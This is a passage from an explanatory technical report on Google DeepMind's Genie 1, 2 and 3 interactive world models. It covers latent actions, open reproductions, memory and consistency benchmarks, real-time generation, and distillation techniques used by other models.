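CoinRun also closely resembles Genie 1's training videos. In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar imitation test in other environments. Genie 1 was not available to them, so they used LAPO, the earlier method from *Learning to Act without Actions*, as an example of a model with a codebook. In Crafter, a 2D survival game, the LAPO agent harvested wood in 35.5% of attempts, against 25% for an agent acting at random. On a task in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, the LAPO agent succeeded in 4.5% of attempts and the random agent in 2.5%. Ayalew and colleagues' own method, which has no codebook, reached 86% in Crafter and 13.5% on the drawer task. LAPO is a much smaller system than Genie 1 and learned from different data, so these scores don't predict how Genie 1 would have done. But they are a reason not to assume that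 the CoinRun result would carry over to other environments.

### Limits, and the decision not to release the model

According to Bruce and colleagues, Genie 1's main weaknesses are that it can hallucinate unrealistic futures, has a memory of only 16 frames, and generates about one frame a second.

Google DeepMind did not release the trained Genie 1 model, its training videos or examples from the dataset. It said it first wanted to engage further with researchers and the video game community, and to ensure that any later release would be respectful, safe and responsible, but it did not specify which harms it had in mind.

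To let others check the method, Bruce and colleagues described a miniature version of Genie 1 that can be trained in under a week on a single mid-range chip. It trains on 10 million steps of an agent pressing random buttons in CoinRun, and it learns six latent actions instead of eight. They say that it learned consistent, playable actions, but they give no scores for it.

### Attempts to reproduce it

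In *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024) built an open version of Genie 1, called GenieRedux, using this recipe. They found that random button presses rarely take the character beyond the start of a level, so the model learns little besides the opening scenes. They therefore trained an agent to play CoinRun well, recorded 10,000 of its games, and trained the model further on those.

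On test games played by the trained agent, GenieRedux's PSNR rose from 23.8 to 32.0. On test games with random button presses, PSNR stayed at 25.5, although another measure of image quality improved. So the new data helped most in the parts of the game that the random agent had not reached. Kazemi and colleagues also report that ΔPSNR, which measures controllability, rose from 0.70 to 1.89, but this result is for GenieRedux-G, a variant that receives the true button presses and has no latent action model.

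The same group then tried to avoid needing a skilled player for each game. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 974 retro games, 483 of them platform games, and trained GenieRedux-G on random play from subsets of these games. They then trained an exploring agent whose reward was the world model's uncertainty, which was higher when the model spread its probabilities over many tokens. The agent learned to move forward and get past obstacles, because new scenery is hard to predict.

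Savov and colleagues compared training on this agent's recordings with training on random play in three games. When the model generated frames one after another, ΔPSNR rose from 1.24 to 2.09 in *Adventure Island II*, from 0.57 to 0.76 in *Super Mario Bros.* and from 0.69 to 2.06 in a Smurfs game. The test videos came from a different agent, so the gain didn't come only from testing the model on the kind of play it had trained on. This is good evidence that varied data improve a Genie-like model. But the model was again given the true button presses, so the work doesn't test Genie 1's central idea of learning controls without labels.

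The *Jasmine* team tested that idea, but when they followed the published recipe strictly, the generated video deteriorated as the model ran. Jafar, an earlier reimplementation by another group, had the same problem. Placing the actions in front of the video tokens solved it. The team suspects that the original description leaves open how to apply masking to video. After the fix, latent actions worked about as well as true button presses in CoinRun.

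The versions with and without the fix had nearly identical training losses, but only one produced faithful video. This weakens the scaling results, because Bruce and colleagues report only the training loss for those runs. A lower loss probably means a better model when only its size changes, but faults that a player would notice within seconds can have little effect on the loss.

### When latent actions fail

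In CoinRun, little moves except the character and the scenery that scrolls with it. Zhang and colleagues predicted from their linear analysis that latent actions would go wrong when something else moves more, and experiments confirm this. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* reports tests with four simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, in front of moving video backgrounds while the camera shook and the bodies changed colour. LAPO did worse than imitating the few labelled examples directly and ignoring the unlabelled video. In similar tests, *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) found that moving backgrounds alone cut LAPO's performance by a factor of 2.7, and all three disturbances together cut it by a factor of 4.4.

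Nikulin and his co-authors, who ran the tests with the cheetah and the humanoid, also question the small codebook. They argue that if a moving background explains more of the change in the picture, training will use the codebook's few bits to encode the background. Their improved method drops the codebook and allows 8,192 numbers per action, in the hope that they will include the true action. Adding true action labels for 2.5% of the data then improved the resulting agents' performance about fourfold, to 44% of what full labelling achieved. This method suits robots better than games, since a person cannot control a game by setting 8,192 numbers.

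The problem comes from what the model has to predict. *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) shows this with scenes rendered twice, with and without the disturbances. The model still received the disturbed frames as input but had to predict the clean version of the next frame. The quality of the latent actions returned to the level that LAPO reaches without disturbances. Real videos have no clean version, so the paper proposes telling a vision-language model what to attend to and using it to produce a target that leaves out the irrelevant motion.

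Latent actions can also carry pieces of the next frame. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* tested this on pairs of robot videos in which different robots made the same movement. The encoder received a current frame showing robot A and a next frame showing robot B. The decoder then received the frame of robot A and the resulting latent action. If the latent action had carried only the movement, the decoder would have drawn robot A in its new position, but it drew something like robot B. Compared with normal use, the match to robot A's true next frame fell by 7.3 decibels, while the match to robot B's fell by only 1.9. Genie 1's latent actions are limited to three bits per step, which leaves much less room for this kind of leak.

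Several fixes target the leak directly. Ayalew and colleagues add a second prediction made from the latent action alone, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail, because it would succeed if the latent contained a picture of the next frame. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) uses pairs of clips that share a first frame, with one clip paused, sped up or reversed. The model's other inputs are the same for both clips, so only the latent can account for the difference in motion.

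Everyday video raises a further problem because the actions don't belong to a single character. The model in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* learned actions tied to a place in the picture, relative to the camera. It could still plan almost as well as models trained with labels after the researchers trained a small network to translate known robot and navigation commands into these latent actions.

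Such results depend on how researchers measure transfer from one body to another. Amarnath (2026), in *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models*, points out that a common score gives full marks to a model that ignores its action. That score checks whether an action borrowed from another character predicts the next frame as well as the character's own action does, and if the model ignores both, the two predictions are equally good. Amarnath's alternative compares the borrowed action with wrong ones:

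$$S = \frac{E_{\text{wrong}} - E_{\text{transfer}}}{E_{\text{wrong}} - E_{\text{self}}}$$

The three $E$ terms are the prediction errors with a wrong action, the borrowed action and the character's own action. If these errors are 0.020, 0.014 and 0.010, the borrowed action closes 60% of the gap between the wrong action and the character's own. When the camera followed the body, the best of five models closed 46% of the gap for an unfamiliar family of animals and 20% for humans. With a fixed camera, sliding the new character across the screen as far as the original had moved scored 0.71, as high as most of the trained models.

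Genie 1's ΔPSNR avoids the fault in the common score because it also compares correct actions with wrong ones. But it counts every pixel, and in a platform game a step to the right scrolls most of the screen. Much of the 1.91 could therefore come from scrolling the view correctly, and the number alone doesn't show how well Genie 1 had learned the way a particular character runs or jumps.

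## Genie 2: three-dimensional worlds from one image

Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 in a blog post on 4 December 2024, about ten months after Genie 1. Parker-Holder and colleagues outlined the architecture in a few sentences and a diagram, and showed the model's abilities in video clips. They gave no parameter count, frame rate, resolution or benchmark score. Bruce and colleagues had measured how realistic Genie 1's video was and how strongly the player's actions affected it, but there are no such measurements for Genie 2.

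### From tokens to latent diffusion

Genie 2 uses the same basic loop as Genie 1. An encoder compresses each frame, a large transformer predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's action, and a decoder turns the prediction into pixels. The encoder and decoder together are called an autoencoder.

Genie 2 probably compresses frames differently from Genie 1, although Google hasn't confirmed this. Genie 1 replaces every patch of a frame with one of 1,024 codes, whereas latent diffusion models like Genie 2 normally keep the encoder's numbers as they are. If an encoder produced (0.9, 0.2), Genie 1 would round it to the nearest code, such as (1, 0), while a latent diffusion model would keep (0.9, 0.2). Keeping the original numbers preserves slight differences in shade and position, which probably matter more in a realistically lit 3D scene than in a platform game with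 flat colours.

Genie 2's transformer also fills in new frames differently. Genie 1 starts with every token masked and settles some of them in each of 25 passes, while Genie 2 uses diffusion, which starts with the whole frame as noise and adjusts all of it at every step. This means a later step can still correct an earlier mistake.

Jack Parker-Holder, who led the project, gave some of the reasons for the change in a16z speedrun's interview *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*. By the time Genie 1 came out, other work had shown that latent diffusion models scale well. The team decided to apply the Genie idea to a larger dataset of 2D and 3D environments. Parker-Holder called Genie 2 a bet that autoregressive generation could scale.

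The transformer has a causal mask, which stops each frame from drawing on later frames. During training, the model could otherwise copy the frame it was supposed to predict. A clip of 100 frames therefore provides about 100 predictions to train on, each using only the frames that came before, as when someone is playing. Large language models and Genie 1's temporal layers use the same kind of mask.

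| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed frame | 920 tokens, each one of 1,024 codes | Latent frame of undisclosed size |
| Generating the next frame | 25 passes over masked tokens | Diffusion, with an undisclosed number of steps |
| Player's controls | 8 numbered codes learned from video | Keyboard and mouse |
| Training video | 30,000 hours of 2D platform games | An undisclosed amount, from 2D and 3D environments |
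| Parameters | 11 billion | Undisclosed |

### Strengthening the player's action

Parker-Holder and colleagues use classifier-free guidance to improve control. They don't explain why Genie 2 needed it, but a likely reason is that the past frames already predict most of the next one. If a robot has been walking forward through a forest, the next frame will look nearly the same whichever key the player presses, so a model can predict it well while making little use of the key.

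In the standard version of guidance, the developers hide the action in a random share of the training examples. The network then learns to predict the next frame both with and without knowing the action. During play, it makes both predictions at each denoising step, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat{v} = v(z_\tau, h, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\,v(z_\tau, h, a) - v(z_\tau, h, \varnothing)\,\big]$$

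Here $z_\tau$ is the partly denoised latent frame, $h$ is the history of earlier frames, $a$ is the player's action, and $v$ is the direction in which the network would change the frame. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the network has no information about the action, which is different from an input showing that the player pressed nothing. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. At 0 the action has no effect, at 1 the model makes its ordinary prediction, and above 1 the
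prediction is pushed further towards frames that fit the action.

The effect is roughly to change the probability of each possible next frame $x$ as follows:

$$p_w(x \mid h, a) \;\propto\; p(x \mid h)\left(\frac{p(x \mid h, a)}{p(x \mid h)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose that, based on the past frames alone, the model gives the robot a 20% chance of stepping left and an 80% chance of continuing forward. The player presses the key for "left", but the model has learned the key's meaning only weakly, so the chance of a step to the left rises to just 50%. A weight of 2 raises that chance to 80%, and a weight of 3 raises it to 94%. The key then works nearly every time, without any further training.

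Guidance requires running the network twice at each denoising step. In image generators, a very high guidance weight also tends to make pictures less varied and unnaturally vivid. In a world model, such distortions would also feed into later frames. Google has not disclosed the weight it used or how much guidance improved control.

### Starting a world and moving through it

Genie 2 accepts only an image as its prompt. To start from text, a user describes a world to Imagen 3, Google's image generator at the time, and picks one of the resulting pictures as the first frame.

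The text therefore affects the world only through what is visible in that picture. One of Google's prompts describes a knight facing three doorways in a cave, with glowing plants behind the first, a corridor of spiked iron plates behind the second and stone steps behind the third. Google's description of the resulting image mentions the plants and the steps, but only a dark cavern behind the middle door. If the spikes weren't visible in the image, Genie 2 had no information about them and would have had to invent whatever lay beyond that door, as it does with everything behind the camera.

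The first frame can also be a photograph or a drawing. Parker-Holder and colleagues turned photographs into scenes with grass blowing in the wind and a flowing river, and made playable worlds from a concept artist's landscapes. They suggest that designers could use this to try out ideas quickly. They also started from Imagen pictures of a paper plane, a dragon, a hawk and a parachute to test how well the model animated different ways of flying.

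Genie 2 replaces Genie 1's numbered codes with standard PC game controls: W, A, S and D to move and the space bar to jump. Google's architecture diagram also shows E as an attack key. The model must identify which part of the picture a key should affect, so that an arrow key moves the robot and not the trees or clouds. The camera can show the world through the character's eyes, from behind the character or a vehicle, or from above at an angle.

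### The missing account of action labels

Genie 2 must have learned during training to connect the W key with forward movement. Parker-Holder and colleagues say only that they trained the model on a large video dataset. They don't say whether the videos came with records of the players' key presses or, if not, how the model learned the controls.

In the a16z speedrun interview, Parker-Holder said the big challenge of the whole project was that large video datasets lack action labels, but he explained only Genie 1's solution, latent actions.

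Nothing Google has published shows how it trained Genie 2 to respond to keyboard and mouse input, but there are at least three ways it could have done so. It could have recorded people playing games, along with their input. It could have trained a network on a small set of such recordings and used it to guess the key presses in unlabelled videos. Or it could have learned latent actions, as in Genie 1, and then used a few labelled examples to match them to keys. Dreamer 4 later did well with few action labels, so Genie 2 may not have needed many.

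Google hasn't disclosed where the videos came from either. Creative Collaboration's *DeepMind’s Genie 2 can generate interactive worlds that look like video games* (2024) points out that many of the clips resemble big-budget games, perhaps because the training data included recordings of people playing them. Google owns YouTube, and has implied that YouTube's terms of service allow it to train models on the site's videos. In Creative Collaboration's view, it is up to the courts to decide whether a model that imitates games this way is an unauthorized copy of them.

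### What the clips showed

The clips show a much wider range of behaviour than Genie 1's running and jumping. Characters open doors, burst balloons and shoot barrels of explosives. Other characters move about and interact with the player. Some scenes contain smoke, splashing water, reflections or coloured light. Parker-Holder and colleagues call abilities like these emergent, meaning they arose from training on a large amount of video.

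An exploding barrel shows that the model has learned what usually happens when someone in a game shoots a barrel, but not that it has learned physics. The same applies to gravity, which Google lists among the things Genie 2 models. On Earth, a dropped object falls about 1.2 metres in the first half second and 4.9 metres in the first second. Google could have checked whether objects in Genie 2 speed up this way, but it published only clips in which the motion looks plausible.

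Genie 2 can also show parts of a scene again after they leave the view. Without a stored map, the transformer must find the relevant earlier frames and redraw their contents from a new angle. Oasis, the Minecraft model released a few weeks earlier, quickly lost the layout of its levels. Parker-Holder later described Genie 2's results as the first signs of memory and consistency, a more modest claim than the announcement's heading, "Long horizon memory".

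In another group of clips, players start from the same frame, press different keys and get different futures. The keys may not be the only cause, because diffusion begins with random noise and two runs can differ even when the player presses the same keys. Google didn't report comparing these clips with repeated runs of a single key sequence, which it would have needed to do to measure how much of the difference the keys caused. The clips also don't show whether the futures are accurate, because an invented world has no true outcome to compare them with.

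Parker-Holder and colleagues included some failures under the heading "Interesting outtakes". In one, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. In another, a character supposed to be snowboarding does parkour instead. Nobody outside Google can tell how common such failures were. heise online's *DeepMind's AI "Genie 2" creates complex interactive 3D worlds from single image* reported that output quality was said to vary considerably at times.

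Google also had its game-playing agent SIMA follow simple instructions in Genie 2's worlds, a test that a later section covers.

### How long the worlds lasted

Parker-Holder and colleagues said Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, but most of the clips they published lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Creative Collaboration remarked that a game wouldn't be much fun if it erased the player's progress every minute or so.

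The technology site Ars Technica was harsher after Genie 3 came out. In *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*, Whitwam (2025) wrote that Genie 2's memory lasted only about 10 seconds in most simulations, and mocked Google for calling this "meager retention" long-horizon memory. Whitwam doesn't say where the figure came from. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) gave the same figure two days later.

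Parker-Holder's own account in the a16z speedrun interview supports much of the criticism. He said Genie 2's worlds "typically degraded after 20 seconds" and were lower in quality than the output of video models at the time.

These figures can all be true because they measure different things. Suppose a player passes a red house, then walks through a forest for 50 seconds. If the forest keeps its style and the trees keep their shape, the world has stayed consistent for nearly a minute. But a model with a 10-second memory window would no longer have the house in its input, and if the player turned back, it might generate a barn there instead. Google's headline figure could describe a walk like this one, while Whitwam's describes how long the model retains the house.

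The best estimate is that a typical Genie 2 world stayed coherent for about 20 seconds, and that only exceptional ones lasted a minute. The 10-second memory figure is plausible but less certain. Later surveys mostly repeated the best case. For example, Bai and colleagues write that Genie 2 stays coherent for about a minute, and Wu and colleagues say it has persistent memory.

### Speed, resolution and access

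The players probably had to wait between frames, even though the clips look smooth. Parker-Holder and colleagues generated the clips with the full base model, not the distilled version that people could play in real time. With the base model, a player could press a key, wait for the next frame and press another. Playing the finished frames at normal speed would hide the waiting.

Google doesn't give the speed of either version, but an example with invented settings shows why the full model would be slow. If it used 64 denoising steps and ran twice per step for guidance, each frame would take 128 runs of a large transformer. Generating 24 frames a second would then take 3,072 runs. A distilled model, trained to reproduce the slower model's output, might need 4 runs per frame, or 96 a second.

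The distilled version had lower output quality. Google didn't say whether this meant blurrier pictures, weaker control or shorter-lived worlds, and the announcement contains no clips from this version. Some reports, including Creative Collaboration's article and *Game Worlds on Tap*, described Genie 2 simply as a real-time system. In August 2025, however, Parker-Holder and Fruchter called Genie 3 Google's first world model to allow real-time interaction, presumably not counting the distilled Genie 2.

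Reports also disagree about Genie 2's resolution. The Decoder gave it as 720p, while PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) reported a maximum of 360p. The lower figure is more credible because PetaPixel's article reproduces Google's comparison of Genie 2 with Genie 3. A widescreen 360p frame has 230,400 pixels, a quarter as many as a 720p frame. It has 16 times as many pixels as one of Genie 1's training frames, but no more than a frame from the enlarged clips on Genie 1's website.

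Google never released Genie 2 to the public (Starling Lab, *World Model News*, 2026). The announcement presented it as research, mainly for training and testing agents, and included no public demo or downloadable model.

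## Genie 3: worlds generated in real time

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, eight months after Genie 2. A user types a description of a world, and the model generates it at 720p and 24 frames a second while the user moves through it. Players had to wait for each frame with Genie 2's full model, and its faster distilled version produced lower-quality output. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, the clips in the Genie 3 announcement are recordings of live play.

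Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter led Genie 3. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that the Genie team began working with Fruchter after Genie 2. Fruchter had co-led the video generator Veo 2 and worked on GameNGen, a Google model that generated the game Doom in real time. According to TechTalks, GameNGen's pictures were low-resolution and it could generate only Doom.

Genie 2 accepted only images as prompts, and at its launch Genie 3 accepted only text. The text also remains an input while the world is running. In Genie 2's cave with three doorways, the spikes behind the middle door were lost unless the opening image showed them. Genie 3 would still have the text when the player reached that door, so it could generate the spikes then.

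### Forty-two milliseconds a frame

At 24 frames a second, a new frame is due every

$$\frac{1000\ \text{ms}}{24} \approx 41.7\ \text{ms}$$

In that time, the model has to process the latest key press and the frames it has already shown, then produce an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Genie 1 took about a second to generate a frame of 14,400 pixels. Genie 3 generates about 22 million pixels a second, roughly 1,500 times as many. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives the speed as 20 to 24 frames a second. At 20, the model would have 50 milliseconds per frame.

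Parker-Holder and Fruchter say the growing history of generated frames makes the task difficult. A player who returns to a place after a minute expects it to look the same, so the model has to find the relevant information from a minute ago. It has to do this several times a second because the player may turn round at any moment.

The delay between pressing a key and seeing its effect depends on the network as well as the model. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder explains that each key press travels over the network to a cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which sends back a frame. If the network takes 60 milliseconds in total and the model takes 42, the player sees the result after about 100 milliseconds, even though frames arrive every 42. A closer data centre would shorten the delay without raising the frame rate.

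In *Genie 3 and the future of neural game engines* (2025), games researcher Togelius describes trying the model before its release. Togelius found the picture smooth but noticed some lag in the controls, and heard that the lag came from the infrastructure serving the model, not the model itself. Google hasn't published measurements that would confirm this.

Parker-Holder also told heise online that Genie is "more of a language model than a classic video model", because it generates frames one after another instead of producing a whole clip at once. It is unclear from this whether Genie 3 predicts tokens, as Genie 1 does, or uses diffusion, as Genie 2 does.

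### One minute of memory, a few minutes of consistency

Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, but that its visual memory reaches back only about one minute. At 24 frames a second, a minute is 1,440 frames, 90 times as many as Genie 1's window holds. Google hasn't said whether the model keeps all of those frames, compresses them or keeps only some of them.

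As with Genie 2, a world can look consistent for longer than the model keeps any particular view in memory. Suppose a player starts in a village square, next to a well with a blue bucket on its rim, and walks away down a lane. If the player comes back after 40 seconds, the frames that show the bucket are still within the memory window, and the model can draw it again. After three minutes, those frames have been out of the window for about two minutes. The model still has the text description and the last minute of the lane, so it will probably generate a square with the same kind of stone and evening light, and a well if the description mentions one, but the bucket may be red or missing.

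Looking back at an object can extend the model's memory of it. If the player looks at the well every 45 seconds, each look adds new frames of the bucket to the history. The model would then be copying its own copies, so small errors could build up, but the bucket could last much longer than a minute. This may be part of why worlds stay consistent for several minutes, although Google hasn't explained it.

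Google's main example shows a ruined Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. The trees to its left go out of view and look the same when they return. This is evidence of recall within the one-minute window, but it can't support the claim about several minutes. Togelius couldn't test that claim because the preview version stopped each world after a minute, but he was told that worlds typically lasted a few minutes before losing coherence.

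*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested eight world models. Each model received an opening image and a sequence of movements that turned the camera away from the scene and then back. An AI judge compared the first frame with the one after the return and gave scores from 0 to 1. In the 30 cases where the camera was supposed to return to its original view, Genie 3 scored 0.947 for showing the same scene, 0.853 for appearance and 0.820 for spatial layout. These were the best scores of any model, ahead of the runner-up, HY-WorldPlay, at 0.907, 0.677 and 0.680.

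These results support Google's claim of short-term recall, with some reservations. Si and colleagues used another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the judge, though they found that people's preferences broadly supported its rankings. They checked that the camera had moved but not that it had completed the turn, and the task is easier if the camera never turns fully away. Even Genie 3 sometimes replaced the original scene with a different one. The benchmark's longest runs lasted 60 seconds, so it didn't test the claim about several minutes either. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten interactive models for between 10 and 60 seconds and found that memory deteriorated more sharply with time than picture quality or response to the controls.

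### Generated consistency and stored geometry

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency emergent, unlike that of NeRFs and Gaussian splatting. The model must have some way of accessing earlier frames, and the announcement presents doing this in real time as an engineering achievement. On this account, the ability to use those frames to redraw the same place without a stored map of where things are emerged from training.

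Gaussian splatting shows what such a map can look like. *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications* (2025) describes how it stores a scene as a large set of soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians. Blob $i$ has a position $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which sets its size, shape and orientation. Its density at a point $x$ is

$$G_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-\mu_i)\right)$$

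Each blob also has a colour and an opacity. To draw a view, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends the ones that cover each pixel, starting with the nearest:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is a blob's colour and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.6 is in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.5, the pixel is 60% red and 20% blue, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever lies behind them. To build the scene, a training program compares images drawn this way with real photographs taken from the same positions, and adjusts the blobs until the images match the photographs.

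A NeRF (neural radiance field) instead trains a neural network to give the colour and density at any point in space. Researchers often call this an implicit representation, because the scene is stored in the network's weights rather than in a list of objects, but Google's announcement groups NeRFs with the explicit methods. The difference matters little to a player returning to a place, since both methods keep a description of the scene that doesn't depend on what the player saw last.

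In a splatted village, the blue bucket would be a cluster of blobs with fixed coordinates. It would stay there indefinitely, and a designer could move it without changing the well. The same calculation would draw it from any angle. *On the Geometric Accuracy of Implicit and Primitive-based Representations* (2025) lists direct control over geometry as one main advantage of explicit methods. Another is speed, because a computer can draw many blobs in parallel without running a neural network for every sample.

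Genie 3 has more trouble when the camera looks back at a scene from somewhere it has not been before. Si and colleagues tested this in another 30 of their cases, and Genie 3's score for spatial layout was 0.520, compared with 0.820 when the camera returned to its original view. The drop may partly reflect the difficulty of judging two pictures taken from different places, but it would also be expected of a model that has to work out a new view from old pictures.

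Experiments with other models show the advantage of stored geometry more directly. *SplatWAM* (2026) describes a model that represents a simulated robot's surroundings as Gaussians and predicts how they change when the robot acts. When the robot arm shut a cube in a drawer and opened the drawer again, the cube reappeared in every trial, while the video models in the comparison often lost it. In *R2M-Bench* (2026), another memory benchmark, the reference for nearly perfect memory is a system that builds and renders 3D scenes.

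The drawback of a stored scene is that anything that moves has to be represented separately. A basic splat of a river shows the water as motionless, and adding a storm would mean changing the colour of every surface and adding rain. Genie 3 generates rivers, storms and animals the same way it generates walls, by predicting the next frame. That is why Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its worlds as far more dynamic than those of the other methods.

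Developers can combine the two approaches. Bai and colleagues describe how the company World Labs generates the geometry itself from a single image, which a user can then explore. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) surveys video models that build a 3D memory as they run and feed it back into the generator, which helps revisited places keep their structure. But building that memory takes time, and mistakes in it often cause faults in the picture.

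### Changing the world by typing

While a Genie 3 world is running, the user can type an instruction to change the weather or to add an object or character. Google calls this feature "promptable world events". In one demonstration, described in Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Google had the model add a herd of deer to a scene of a person skiing down a mountain. The deer didn't move very realistically.

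Google hasn't published a formula for this, but the definition of a world model from the start of this report needs only one more input:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t},\, c_{1:t})$$

The actions $a$ are the player's movement controls, and $c$ is the text, which consists of the opening description and any later instructions. The player continuously steers a character or camera with a small, fixed set of controls. The player can also use text to request almost anything, but does so only occasionally, and these requests change the world directly rather than through the character or camera.

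If the skier reaches a closed gate, the player has no key to press to open it. The player could type "the gate opens", and the gate might swing open, but the skier would not have opened it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that the agent itself does not necessarily perform these events. An AI agent learning to open gates would gain little from such a scene.

Events are more useful for testing how an agent responds to surprises. Fruchter gave the example of a self-driving car avoiding a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. A researcher could simulate the same street with and without the pedestrian and compare what the car does.

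It is unclear how reliably Genie 3 follows such instructions. Togelius found that prompts in general gave limited control and small changes to the wording often didn't have the intended effect. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) includes benchmarks for free-form text instructions and for switching between text and camera controls, but Genie 3's available interface did not support those tests. The paper's tests of Genie 3 cover only camera navigation and spatial memory.

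### What Google said Genie 3 could not do

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limitations. The first is the small range of actions. In the preview, Togelius could move, turn the camera and "jump", which did different things depending on the world. Text events don't make up for this, as the example of the skier's gate shows.

Genie 3 also has trouble simulating several independent agents in one world. If two characters are playing football, for instance, the model must predict how each reacts to the other and to the ball, along with the physics. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this an ongoing research challenge.

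Genie 3 does not reproduce real places with geographic accuracy. A prompt for Venice may produce convincing canals, but users can't rely on them to learn the city's layout. Text is often legible only if the user included the words in the world description, so shop signs that the model invents are likely to be gibberish. The model supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction.

Parker-Holder also told a16z speedrun that in scenes with a lot of movement, "the motion tends to reduce" rather than the picture breaking down. TechTalks also reported errors in physics and occasional hallucinations, such as people who seemed to walk backwards.

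Most of the limitations listed for Genie 3 also apply to Genie 4. Google DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 repeats the warnings about multiple agents, real places and text, and lists a shorter session length of around a minute.

### The restricted preview and its critics

Google DeepMind gave a small group of academics and creators early access to Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that open-ended worlds generated in real time create new safety challenges, and that the company wanted feedback from people in different fields while it worked out the risks and how to reduce them. They don't name specific risks. The general public first got access through the app described in a later section.

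PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here* suggests that money was also a reason. The article argues that generating whole worlds is too expensive to do at scale, and notes that ordinary games have for decades kept track of more than a minute of play. Its evidence on cost is thin, since the main figure is what another company spent on a demonstration of generated dialogue. But the concern is reasonable, because an ordinary game can run on the player's own computer, while Genie 3 needs a cluster of specialized chips for the whole session. Google hasn't said how many chips each player needs. When a16z speedrun asked what a wider release would take, Parker-Holder said many things needed work and responsible development mattered most, but didn't discuss cost.

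Some observers expected the technology to replace game engines. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of AI, predicted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* that a neural network would one day absorb all the complexity of the Unreal Engine. Togelius disagrees because game studios need to make small, precise changes without disturbing everything else, and a stored description of the world lets a whole team do this at once. He thinks the technology is more immediately useful for coming up with ideas. The prompts that worked best, such as racing a Ferrari through Greenwich Village, produced dull versions of existing games, while an odd request for photorealistic, real-life Tetris produced something worth exploring.

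A more serious objection concerns training agents, Google's main purpose. TechTalks quotes Philip, who runs the channel AI Explained, asking how agents could ever become fully reliable in worlds with inaccurate physics. The Genie 3 researchers replied that an agent's failure in a generated world can reveal a problem, though success there can't guarantee success in the real world. At the press briefing that Engadget covered, Parker-Holder said nobody would use Genie as an agent's only training environment yet.

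The reply is sensible but slightly overstates what the simulation can show. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the driving system may be at fault, or the model may have made the pedestrian appear from nowhere. Engineers would have to work out which happened before they could learn from the failure. Generated worlds are still a cheap way to find situations worth checking, but that is a much smaller role than replacing real-world tests.

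Google has not published a technical report on Genie 3. The abstract of its NeurIPS talk, *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, repeats the claims about speed and consistency without adding measurements, and Si and colleagues cite only the original blog post as a source on the model. Outsiders can measure how often Genie 3 brings a scene back correctly, but without knowing the model's size, training data or memory design, they can't tell why it sometimes brings back a different one.

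## How published models achieve real-time speed and longer memory

Google has published no full technical paper on Genie 2, Genie 3 or Genie 4, but several other groups have explained in detail how their own models work. Their papers show ways to get results like Genie's, but they aren't evidence of how Genie works.

GameNGen and Oasis, the best-known real-time systems of 2024, each generated a single game. GameNGen ran Doom at 20 frames a second on one TPU (Zhang, Qian et al., *Matrix-Game 4.0*, 2026). *WorldPlay* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) classes Oasis, which has a short memory, among the systems that put speed first.

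Matrix-Game 4.0, which Skywork AI released in October 2026, runs on a single gaming graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090. It generates 480p video at 60 frames a second, and a key press takes 112 milliseconds to affect the picture. A very simple game engine keeps track of the world and draws a rough version of each frame, which the video model turns into a detailed one. Like other real-time world models, the video model still has to run fast, keep its picture from decaying, and make a place look the same when the player returns.

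### From dozens of denoising steps to one or two

A diffusion model takes many small steps because the correct direction changes along the way. When a new frame is still pure noise, an enemy could end up on the left or the right, so the network's first prediction points towards a blurred average of the two. A single large step in that direction would produce a blurred image. After a small step, the image leans slightly to one side, and the next prediction is sharper.

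Distillation avoids this by training a second network, the student, to reproduce the results of the first, the teacher. If the teacher adds no new randomness along the way, each pattern of starting noise leads to one particular image, and the student can learn to produce that image directly.

Matrix-Game 4.0 begins with a method called consistency distillation. The teacher takes a noisy group of frames $z_t$, at noise level $t$, and makes one small step to a slightly cleaner version, $z_{t-\Delta}$. The student $G$ predicts the finished frames from the noisier version, and a slowly updated copy of the student, $\bar{G}$, predicts them from the cleaner one. Training reduces the difference $d$ between the two predictions:

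$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(G(z_t, t, h),\ \bar{G}(z_{t-\Delta},\, t-\Delta,\, h)\big)\right]$$

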